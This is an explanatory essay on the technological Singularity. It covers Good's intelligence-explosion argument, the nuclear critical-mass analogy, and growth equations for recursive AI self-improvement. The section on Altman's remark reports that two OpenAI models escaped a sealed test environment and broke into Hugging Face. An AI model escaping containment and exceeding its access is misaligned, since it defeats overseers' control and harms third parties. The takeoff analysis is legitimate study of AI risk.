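# The technological Singularity: the critical-mass argument and the forecasts for 2030 to 2050

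## What the word "Singularity" means

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothesised point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it once machines become better than people at designing machines, because each generation then builds a cleverer successor without human inventors. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, spread through science fiction and popular books, and reached academic philosophy only around 2010. Many published forecasts place the Singularity between 2030 and 2050, and in July 2026 the head of one of the largest AI companies announced that it had already begun.

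People use the word "Singularity" to mean different things. Some mean a long acceleration of technology with no particular date. Others mean a moment after which forecasting fails, a feedback loop among machines, or a merger of people with their computers. Evidence for one of these may not support another.

### A term borrowed from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. When the equations of physics produce a singularity, physicists usually conclude that the equations have failed. Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives the example of the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled a nucleus as planets circle the sun. A quick calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy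 and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, with zero distance and infinite attraction between them. Physicists took this as a flaw in the model, not as evidence that atoms are singularities, and spent the next few decades working out quantum theory, in which the infinity disappears. In general relativity, a black hole likewise has a point of infinite density at its centre. Hut, an astrophysicist, explains that his colleagues use "singularity" there as shorthand for a core that a better theory will one day describe. He thinks predictions of a technological singularity are wrong for the same reason.

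That objection holds against anyone who takes the infinity literally, but few people do. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) adopts the strict definition, an infinite change of some observable quantity in finite time, but grants that the laws of physics will probably prevent it. Most writers base the idea on a black hole's event horizon, the boundary some way out from the centre from behind which no light or other signal returns, although the name refers to the centre itself. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) argues that the technological usage comes from black holes rather than from mathematics, and uses the horizon to explain it.

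### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's machine

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his friend von Neumann, who helped to found computer science. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He put the previous sentence in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words, but not this one, so the word could be either man's. Ulam (1957) admitted in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had sent off the first draft in a hurry.

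In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function swings so wildly, rather than simply growing, that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam and von Neumann both knew this, but nothing in the obituary shows whether Ulam meant the term in that sense. If he did, he was describing unpredictability more than infinite speed.

The remark does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's own published worry from those years was about power outgrowing politics. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he wrote that the globe was "dangerously small" and its political units "dangerously unstable" for the explosiveness people would be able to create by 1980.

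The machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the idea in Good's work as early as 1959, but the version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
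2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

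Good doesn't fully justify the step from "even better machines" to an explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the argument and supplies part of what is missing. In his version, a machine that is better than people at design can design something more intelligent than anything people could have designed. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

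Intelligence could keep rising without exploding. The gains might shrink, as in the sequence 1, 1½, 1¾, ..., which rises forever without passing 2, or each redesign might take longer than the one before. Chalmers therefore treats the speed and size of the gains as separate premises, which a critic can deny one at a time. He argues that human-level AI will soon lead to AI above the level of the most intelligent human, and that this will soon lead to AI far above that level. By "soon" he means within decades, and he sets aside "defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such AI.

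Good was less certain three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of the baby Newton. People would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it for a better design. In a footnote, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", a modest definition that, unlike one based on infinity, could be checked. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though he thought this unlikely.

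### Vinge's horizon and Kurzweil's merger

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, compares the coming change with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would leave people about as far behind as people left the animals, and human models of the future would stop applying. Vinge thought that novelists had felt this first, when their careful extrapolations kept ending at an "opaque wall across the future".

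Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. He distinguishes weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind, and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

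The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), and thirteen did. In his reply, Vinge retreated from the claim that the far side of the Singularity is unknowable to the claim that progress under superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998) accepted that on a mailing list. He also complained, in a message that Michael Lorrey (1998) quoted, that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes will come with superhumans. The complaint is fair, because the version Vinge defended is far milder than total unknowability, a striking claim that hardly anyone will defend under questioning.

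The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the word to a mass audience, describes a Singularity in which people and machines merge. Eden treats this as a different event from the arrival of superintelligent machines. In the machine version, people may face one of the greatest threats to their existence, while in Kurzweil's version their descendants become the superintelligence and overcome disease, ageing and hunger on the way. Hutter doubts that the two versions would stay distinct for long. A biological brain has limited capacity, so only the artificial part of an augmented person could undergo an intelligence explosion. He expects that part to make the brain superfluous eventually, which would make merger a slower route to the machine version.

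### Three schools and three traits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gives the most useful classification of these meanings in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He identifies three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, to which he assigns Kurzweil, starts from the claim that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. In the mathematics of the Singularity, growth accelerates only when its percentage rate rises. A savings account at a fixed 3 per cent interest grows exponentially and adds more money every year, but its growth does not accelerate in this sense.

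The event-horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict a superhuman mind would have to be at least as smart. The intelligence-explosion school descends from Good and includes Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that intelligence improves technology, which in turn improves intelligence, in a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence quickly arrives. The comparison of this process to fissions in a nuclear chain reaction goes back to Alan Turing.

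The core claims of the three schools are compatible, but their strong claims conflict. On the core claims, technology that feeds on itself is more likely to reach the point of improving on human intelligence, the improved intelligence then produces further improvements, and a world with such minds in it would be strange. On the strong claims, extending the trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the horizon claim that the future beyond that point can't be predicted. It also contradicts the explosion claim, because progress in an explosion would leave the old curve and run at the speed of transistors. The horizon and explosion claims are also in tension, since "a rapid ascent that continues until it meets physical limits" is a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon. Yudkowsky complained of people mashing the schools into "Singularity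 paste", and the mixture is still common. Forecasters take the date from a smooth curve and the mechanism from Good, then use Vinge to justify not describing what happens next.

After several years of conferences and an edited volume, Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a mid-century singularity share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. These three traits help exclude loose uses of the word, but the agreement is partly verbal. Depending on the author, what accelerates may be intelligence, computations per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through matter, and the discontinuity may last hours or decades. One can also accept two of the traits and reject the third. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the step more important than earlier ones in cosmic history.

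A better test of a definition is whether anything could show that the event had happened.

| Sense | The event | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | None; a continuing trend | Doubling times keep shortening in a quantity chosen beforehand. For the strong claim, inventions arrive on the dates the curves give |
| Event horizon | The first minds smarter than any human | Forecasters with good records start to do no better than guesswork, and experts cannot follow new advances even with an explanation |
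| Intelligence explosion | Machines take over the design of machines | Each AI system does most of the work of designing its successor, and progress per year rises from one generation to the next |
| Merger | People with built-in technology outthink everyone else | Augmented people beat both the best unaided people and the best separate machines at most intellectual work |
| Strict singularity | A quantity becomes infinite | Nothing could, since no instrument returns an infinite reading |

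The horizon is the hardest of these to establish, because ordinary forecasts often fail anyway, and one would need to know how often they failed before. An explosion would be hard to observe in full. Hutter points out that outside observers could record events and study them in slow motion only for a while, with a growing lag. Eventually their recording technology would fall short, and a society of very advanced minds might look to them like random noise. They could therefore document only the beginning of an explosion and would have to infer the rest.

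### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Forecasters mostly give dates for something more specific than "the Singularity", and three terms recur. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary a good deal. Hutter defines it as general intelligence at the human level or beyond, while Chalmers, who calls it "AI", defines it as at least as intelligent as the average human. A system could meet one forecaster's definition of AGI years before it met another's.

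The large surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI because it covers physical work such as plumbing as well as intellectual work such as proving theorems, and it excludes machines that do the work better but cost more than people.

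Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his definition of superintelligence as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". Chalmers defines it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence, which rules out Vinge's weak superhumanity.

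A forecast date for the Singularity is meaningful only if the forecaster names the event. Chalmers lists four early forecasts: Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. These events differ, so human-level AI could arrive by 2030, as Kurzweil predicted, before anyone has built Good's ultraintelligent machine.

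### Hard cases

The Industrial Revolution is a good first test because nobody disputes that it happened. Hanson, whom Hutter cites, estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Growth clearly accelerated, and for a farming society the change came close to what Ulam described, since human affairs as farmers knew them did not continue. But people with ordinary brains did all of it, so it was not a singularity on Good's, Vinge's or Eden's account. The accelerating-change school can cite it as one of its best examples, though only as part of the trend.

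Suppose next that AGI matches an average person, but progress stays slow and machines take two more centuries to surpass the best people. There is no intelligence explosion, and Chalmers's argument fails because it says the further advance will come "soon". Vinge's position is less clear, because he calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity on one page and says the same of the intellectual runaway on a later page. The Singularity would come two centuries after AGI under the first description, but never under the second. A forecast of AGI can therefore serve as a forecast of the Singularity only if we assume that progress after AGI will be fast.

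The opposite case is very fast progress without superintelligence. In 1962 Good described machines "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, which would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, mostly without inspiration. He expected them to transform research and trade, but did not count this as the explosion. Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds there would be a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", a golden age that would also be an end of progress. The accelerating-change school would call such a world a Singularity as long as the trends continued. So would anyone using what Chalmers calls the loose sense of the word, ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. Two people living through it could therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the Singularity had come.

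### Altman's remark

A similar disagreement arose in the summer of 2026. On 25 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". He expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that we are not. They attribute to Vinge a two-part definition, that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and that it repeatedly improves itself, and they find that today's systems meet neither part. A language model's internal parameters are fixed once training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a smarter model takes another training run, with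 new data that people have curated and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Riemer and Peter grant that models now generate training data and write some of the code around themselves, but say that all of this happens within a loop that people start. They also object to the word "surpass", because models draft contracts better than nearly everyone but fail at things any child can do, so there is no single scale of ability on which machines could overtake people.

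Riemer and Peter are right that a model's parameters are fixed while it runs, but this does little to weaken Good's argument. His argument requires a machine that can design a better machine, which it could do without rewriting itself while running. A series of frozen models, each produced by a new training run, would meet this requirement if the models did the designing. Who starts the training run matters less than who supplies the ideas for it, so we should measure how much models contribute through the help with data and code that Riemer and Peter concede. They also describe Vinge's view too narrowly, since he counted networks, interfaces and altered brains as possible routes to superhuman intelligence.

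A better objection is that there is no single scale of intelligence. Chalmers admits that his argument, as he first states it, assumes some measure on which any two systems can be compared. Good's loop probably needs a weaker assumption, though, because it depends mainly on skill at designing AI. A model could be very good at that and still be bad at much of what children do.

None of this justifies Altman's remark. If he meant Vinge's horizon, he could not know that the far side will be hugely positive, yet he forecast that at almost the same time. If he meant accelerating change, there is no threshold to be inside, because the curve is smooth. If he meant Good's sense, the remark is at least either true or false, depending on how much of the work of building the next model present models already do.

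## Knowledge as a chain reaction: the idea of a critical mass

If AI models already do part of the work of building their successors, how much must they do before progress sustains itself? Writers on the Singularity often compare that point to critical mass in a nuclear pile.

### How a pile becomes self-sustaining

When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape from the pile, some are absorbed by other materials, and some hit another uranium atom and split it too. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Every chain of fissions dies out if k is below 1, while each round has on average more fissions than the last if k is above 1. Adding uranium raises k because a neutron in a larger pile passes more atoms before it reaches the edge. The critical mass is the amount of uranium that brings k to 1.

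The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team first reached that point on 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The pile held about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide among 330 tonnes of graphite. Fermi had calculated that it would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. When the team added the 57th, they held the reaction down with rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium, then drew the last rod out in stages. After each stage the neutron level rose and then settled. At 3.25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would not settle. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, until he shut the pile down.

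Because k was only 1.0006, the fissions needed about 1,150 rounds to double. These took two minutes, or roughly a tenth of a second per round, which is very slow for neutrons. The rounds were slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, when the fragments of split atoms break down further. Without these delayed neutrons, k in Fermi's pile would have stayed below 1. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a doubling time of a tenth of a second for a pile that reached the same k on its prompt neutrons alone. The multiplication factor k therefore determines how much a chain grows per round, while the generation time, the length of a round, determines how quickly that growth happens. An increase of only 0.65 per cent in k would have made the reactor impossible to control by hand.

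### Turing's sub-critical minds

Eight years later, Turing (1950) used the pile as an analogy for thought in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He was answering Ada Lovelace, who had written that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On that view, a machine responds to an idea put into it and then falls quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes it. In Turing's pile analogy, an idea entering a mind is like a neutron entering a pile from outside. The disturbance dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile.

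Turing thought that most human minds are sub-critical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a "smallish proportion" are super-critical and may turn one idea into a whole theory made up of "secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas". He considered animal minds very definitely sub-critical.

Turing claimed much less about machines. He asked "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" but did not answer the question. He began that part of the paper by admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he described the pile analogy as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". Elsewhere in the paper he said that machines would soon help to write their own programs, but he didn't connect this with the pile. His super-critical machine has ideas of its own but doesn't build a better machine. Good added that step. In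 *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, published posthumously in 1996, Turing says that machines may at times make "new and very interesting statements". Such statements would be enough to answer Lovelace, and a sub-critical machine could make them.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each idea leads on average to k others. One idea then leads to k ideas in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on. Let S be the total, including the first idea. Each of the first idea's k successors starts a chain of the same average size, so S = 1 + kS. When k is below 1, this gives S = 1/(1 − k).

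| k | Total after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 173 | 2.1 million | no limit |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 increases the total from 9 to 100. The formula also explains why Fermi's neutron level settled at a higher value each time the rod was pulled out a little. Stray neutrons were always starting new chains, and pulling the rod out made those chains longer.

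After ten rounds, the rows for 0.99 and 1.01 differ by a tenth, and someone who had seen only those rounds could hardly tell which chain would stop.

These figures are averages. If the number of successors to each idea follows a Poisson distribution, about 98 of every 100 chains that start from a single idea at k = 1.01 still die out. A pile has far too many neutrons for this to matter, but a young field with a handful of ideas could be just above the threshold and still die out by chance. A mind can also be very productive without being super-critical. At k = 0.99, one idea would lead to a hundred on average, which is plenty for a theory, whereas a mind that stayed above 1 would tend never to be finished with anything. Turing's brilliant minority are probably just below the threshold, or above it only briefly.

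### Yudkowsky's multiplication factor

Yudkowsky retold the story of the pile in November 2008, during a long public argument with Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. His blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* points out that a 57th layer of bricks looks much like a 56th, yet a pile with a multiplication factor k of 1.0006 behaves very differently from one with a k of 0.9994. Anyone who had predicted the new pile's behavior from the smaller ones would have been badly wrong. He admitted that a self-improving AI would be less regular than a uranium pile, since nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and discoveries have no common unit of measurement. One would have to take a broad view and estimate the AI's average multiplication factor.

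A commenter whom others in the thread call Tyrrell objected that the story supports the other side at least as well, because Fermi could work out the threshold beforehand from a precise model, whereas Yudkowsky had a general warning that trends can break.

The nuclear pile shows only that a gradual change in a cause can have an abrupt effect. The claim that AI has a similar threshold needs separate evidence.

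By 2013 Yudkowsky was more careful. He wrote in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that "No argument by analogy is intended", and the paper uses k mainly to sort other people's positions. With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Returns to effort might be logarithmic, for example, so that a million units of work on self-improvement give back 6, and reinvesting those 6 adds almost nothing. With k slightly above 1 there is "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of an economy that was already growing exponentially. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. The "explosion" needs a prompt k well above 1. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories before it can improve is like a pile that depends on late neutrons, whereas one that can rewrite its own software or get more computers can reinvest its gains at once.

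Some people also use the atomic bomb to argue that AI might suddenly become much more powerful. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates this argument from the critical-mass argument. The jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, with no source of intermediate strength between them, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

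### The premises

Without the uranium, the critical-mass argument has four premises:

1. Ideas lead to further ideas.
2. The yield, k, rises with the stock of knowledge or with the ability of the minds at work.
3. With enough knowledge or ability, k passes 1.
4. Nothing soon pulls it back.

Ideas lead to further ideas. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* follows one such chain from farming through settled trade and records of debt to writing. Ideas differ from one another far more than the fissions in a nuclear chain reaction do, so the average number of new ideas each one leads to depends on what counts as one idea. Growth in the number of ideas also doesn't guarantee unlimited growth in their total value. If each idea led to an average of 1.01 others, each worth 2 per cent less than the idea before it, the number of ideas would grow without limit, but the whole chain would be worth only about a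 hundred times as much as the first idea.

It is harder to settle whether the yield rises with the stock of knowledge. A uranium atom splits only once, whereas people can reuse a theorem as often as they like, and every new idea gives later ones more to combine with. In that respect, knowledge should sustain a chain reaction better than uranium. But people tend to find the easy ideas first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the fishing-out effect, after a standard model in economics, and there is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. There is a stronger case that the yield rises with ability, since, as Yudkowsky remarks, mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice.

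A yield that keeps rising may still never reach 1. A heap of natural uranium without graphite stays sub-critical at any size, because enlarging it keeps more neutrons from escaping but does not stop the uranium from absorbing them without splitting. Ideas are also lost when nobody checks them or when they don't reach anyone who could use them. If each idea prompts three proposals, k is 0.9 when 30 per cent survive and 1.2 when 40 per cent do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) accounts for this loss in a model of AI research with the fraction of a potential gain that gets through evaluation, training and deployment into the next system. Even highly autonomous AI can have a low fraction if its work fails evaluation. The fraction may also fall as output grows, because human reviewers and experimental equipment become bottlenecks.

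The gains must also go back into research. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who buys a $10,000 bond, collects $500 a year in interest and spends it, so his income never grows. If he reinvested the interest at the same 5 per cent, he would have about $115,000 after fifty years. Similarly, an AI tool that saves researchers time contributes to the chain reaction only if they use that time to build better AI.

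The analogy is also hard to quantify because intelligence, unlike mass, has no agreed unit. A reader commenting on *Recursion, Magic*, another of the 2008 posts, proposed that an AI would need "a certain critical mass of intelligence" to take off and asked how much that would be. Ord shows how much the choice of scale matters even in chess. Programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because the rating is a logarithm of playing strength.

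Yudkowsky gives only bounds for the critical mass. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, after trying perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms, so a fairly stupid process can produce it with enough search. At the other end, an AI as able as von Neumann, exploring computer science faster and more widely than any human designer has, should set off an explosion if anything can. His median guess lies somewhere in the middle, which leaves most of the range open. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another supplement to the 2025 book, suggests that the human threshold may have been a mix of factors, each of which had to be good enough. If AI's critical mass is also a mix, AI could improve for years on every measure but one, with little visible effect until the last one caught up.

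The remaining premise is that nothing will soon bring k back down. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* includes a dialogue in which one character says that every such process runs into a limit, and the other answers that a bullet also has a limited speed. That is true, but it doesn't show that the limit is high. Ord lists several constraints that might stop AI far short of the best possible intelligence, including the supply of training data and the limits of neural networks as a method. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as it approaches the limits of the current approach, so a period of self-amplification ends by itself, though a breakthrough may later start another. The uranium analogy is misleading in one respect, because an intelligent system may look for ways around an obstacle, whereas bricks, as Yudkowsky observes, don't push the cadmium rod back out.

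### Growth without acceleration

Suppose that all four premises hold, that k settles at 1.01, and that a round takes a year. The yearly flow of new ideas then grows by 1 per cent a year indefinitely. This growth is exponential, but its rate is constant, and the Singularity requires a rising rate. In Fermi's pile, likewise, the fourteenth doubling took two minutes, as long as the first. Ord argues that AI progress would also be exponential, and no faster, if each trip round the feedback loop took a fixed time and improved the system by a fixed proportion.

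Growth accelerates only if k keeps rising or the rounds get shorter. The neutrons in a nuclear pile do not add uranium, so k stays constant unless someone moves a control rod. New ideas, however, add to the stock of knowledge, and in AI research they also increase the ability of the minds doing the work. If the yield rises with either, the chain raises its own k as it runs, and growth accelerates. If fishing out dominates, k falls as the chain runs and may drop below 1 again. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which people who speak of a critical mass rarely defend.

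Some recent authors use "critical" for a higher threshold than Turing's. Burtsev defines a reproduction number as the boost each improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks. When his number is exactly 1 and other research effort is constant, the two effects cancel and costs fall by a steady percentage each year, which is already exponential progress. Above 1, the percentage rises. AI research could therefore be past Turing's threshold, where growth becomes self-sustaining, and still be well short of Burtsev's, where it starts to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and its rough calculation puts current returns below that threshold.

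Fast progress is poor evidence that AI research has crossed Burtsev's threshold, because money, staff and computing power can all speed up research without changing his number. A system that has just crossed the threshold also looks much like one that has not. Feedback can matter even below the threshold. In one of his illustrative runs, the number never reaches 1, but AI's help with research still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years out of 24.

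### One mind, a community or a population of machines

Turing asked about single minds, but ideas also spread between people. In a research community, k is the average number of new ideas that one idea prompts across all members. If each idea prompts 0.3 new ideas in its author and 0.1 in each of ten readers, the community's k is 1.3, although the k of each individual mind is far below 1.

Human science may therefore have gone critical long ago. Its growth does not prove this, because more people and better instruments also bring in new ideas from outside, much as stray neutrons fed Fermi's pile. But if it has, capable machines would raise a k that was already above 1, or shorten the rounds, rather than carry research across Turing's threshold. The question would then be how far this speedup would go and how long it would last.

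Yudkowsky describes two extremes, one in which a single machine mind becomes super-critical and one in which a community of machines does. In the first, local extreme, AI designs differ too much to share improvements, the leading projects keep secrets, and one system passes the critical value of 1 through a discovery that nobody else has. A lead of seven days might then become a very large one. In the second, global extreme, similar AIs trade improvements freely and no single system could take off alone. He leans towards the local extreme because he expects very large returns from self-improvement, though he concedes that chess programs improved faster once their authors shared code. Humans would probably be left out of the global version too, because an improvement that one AI can copy from another cannot be copied into a brain.

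Whether a chain reaction occurs can depend on how freely improvements spread. Suppose an advance at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.6 further advances there and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain a chain reaction by itself, but together they have a k of 1.1. Burtsev proves a general version of this for networks in which improvements spread without delay. An inspector who tested each laboratory separately would find them all sub-critical and miss the chain reaction between them.

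## The mathematics of accelerating growth

Most mathematical models of the Singularity track a single quantity, A, rather than the individual ideas and rounds of a chain reaction. A may stand for knowledge, software efficiency or the ability of machines. The models assume that how fast A rises depends on how high it already is.

### The growth equation

The usual equation is

dA/dt = cA^p

Here dA/dt is the yearly gain in A at a given moment, c is a constant, and p is the growth exponent, which determines how strongly the gain depends on A. Doubling A doubles the yearly gain when p is 1, quadruples it when p is 2, and raises it by only 41 per cent when p is ½. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(p−1). As A rises, this rate stays constant if p is 1, falls if p is below 1, and rises if p is above 1.

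In the following table, A starts at 1 and c is 0.1, so growth begins at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of p.

| Year | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

If p = 1, growth is exponential and A doubles every 6.9 years. If p = 2, A equals 10/(10 − t), where t is the time in years. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and the infinite series of doublings fits into ten years. The curve is a hyperbola, with a finite-time singularity at year 10. It looks unremarkable for a long time, and at year 5 A is only 21 per cent higher than it would be under exponential growth.

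*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives the time to blow-up for any p above 1 as A₀^(1−p)/(c(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting value. This equals 1 divided by the product of the starting growth rate and p − 1. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year, the wait is 10 years for p = 2, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes that the singularity recedes as the exponent approaches 1 "but never actually goes away".

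This makes the date very hard to estimate from data when p is slightly above 1. With p at 1.1, A reaches 2.87 after ten years, against 2.72 for the exponential. Few measurements of technology are good enough to distinguish the two curves, even though only the first ever becomes infinite, which it does within a century.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have a standard way to model how research produces ideas, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take from the economist Charles Jones:

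(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left side is the percentage growth rate of A, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. It would be 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubled progress, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

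Suppose first that people do all the research and their number stays constant. The growth exponent is then 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so percentage growth slows. To keep A growing exponentially, research effort must grow exponentially too. A then grows r = λ/β times as fast as the effort, where r is the returns to research effort. If r is ½, effort must grow by 4 per cent a year to keep A growing by 2 per cent.

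Now suppose that software does all the research. Effort is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software turns it into research. If A stands for that efficiency, I = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = θC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Better software supplies more labour, which adds λ to the exponent, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1.

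If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.52 through extra labour and lowers it by a factor of 1.32 because ideas get harder to find. On balance the growth rate rises by 15 per cent, so each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. Here r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but p would be 1.1 and the blow-up would take twice as long. An estimate of r alone is therefore enough to determine which side of the threshold research is on, but not when the blow-up would occur.

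The derivation relies on strong assumptions. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues, points out that holding computing power constant is conservative, because more computers would add research effort. But the model leaves out experiments. If progress needs experiments that use a lot of computing power, and better software does little to reduce that need, the model overstates the case for an explosion.

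Ord adds that this models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since A measures how efficiently a given amount of research labour can run. Such an explosion resembles hiring ever more researchers of the same ability. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research into making itself more intelligent.

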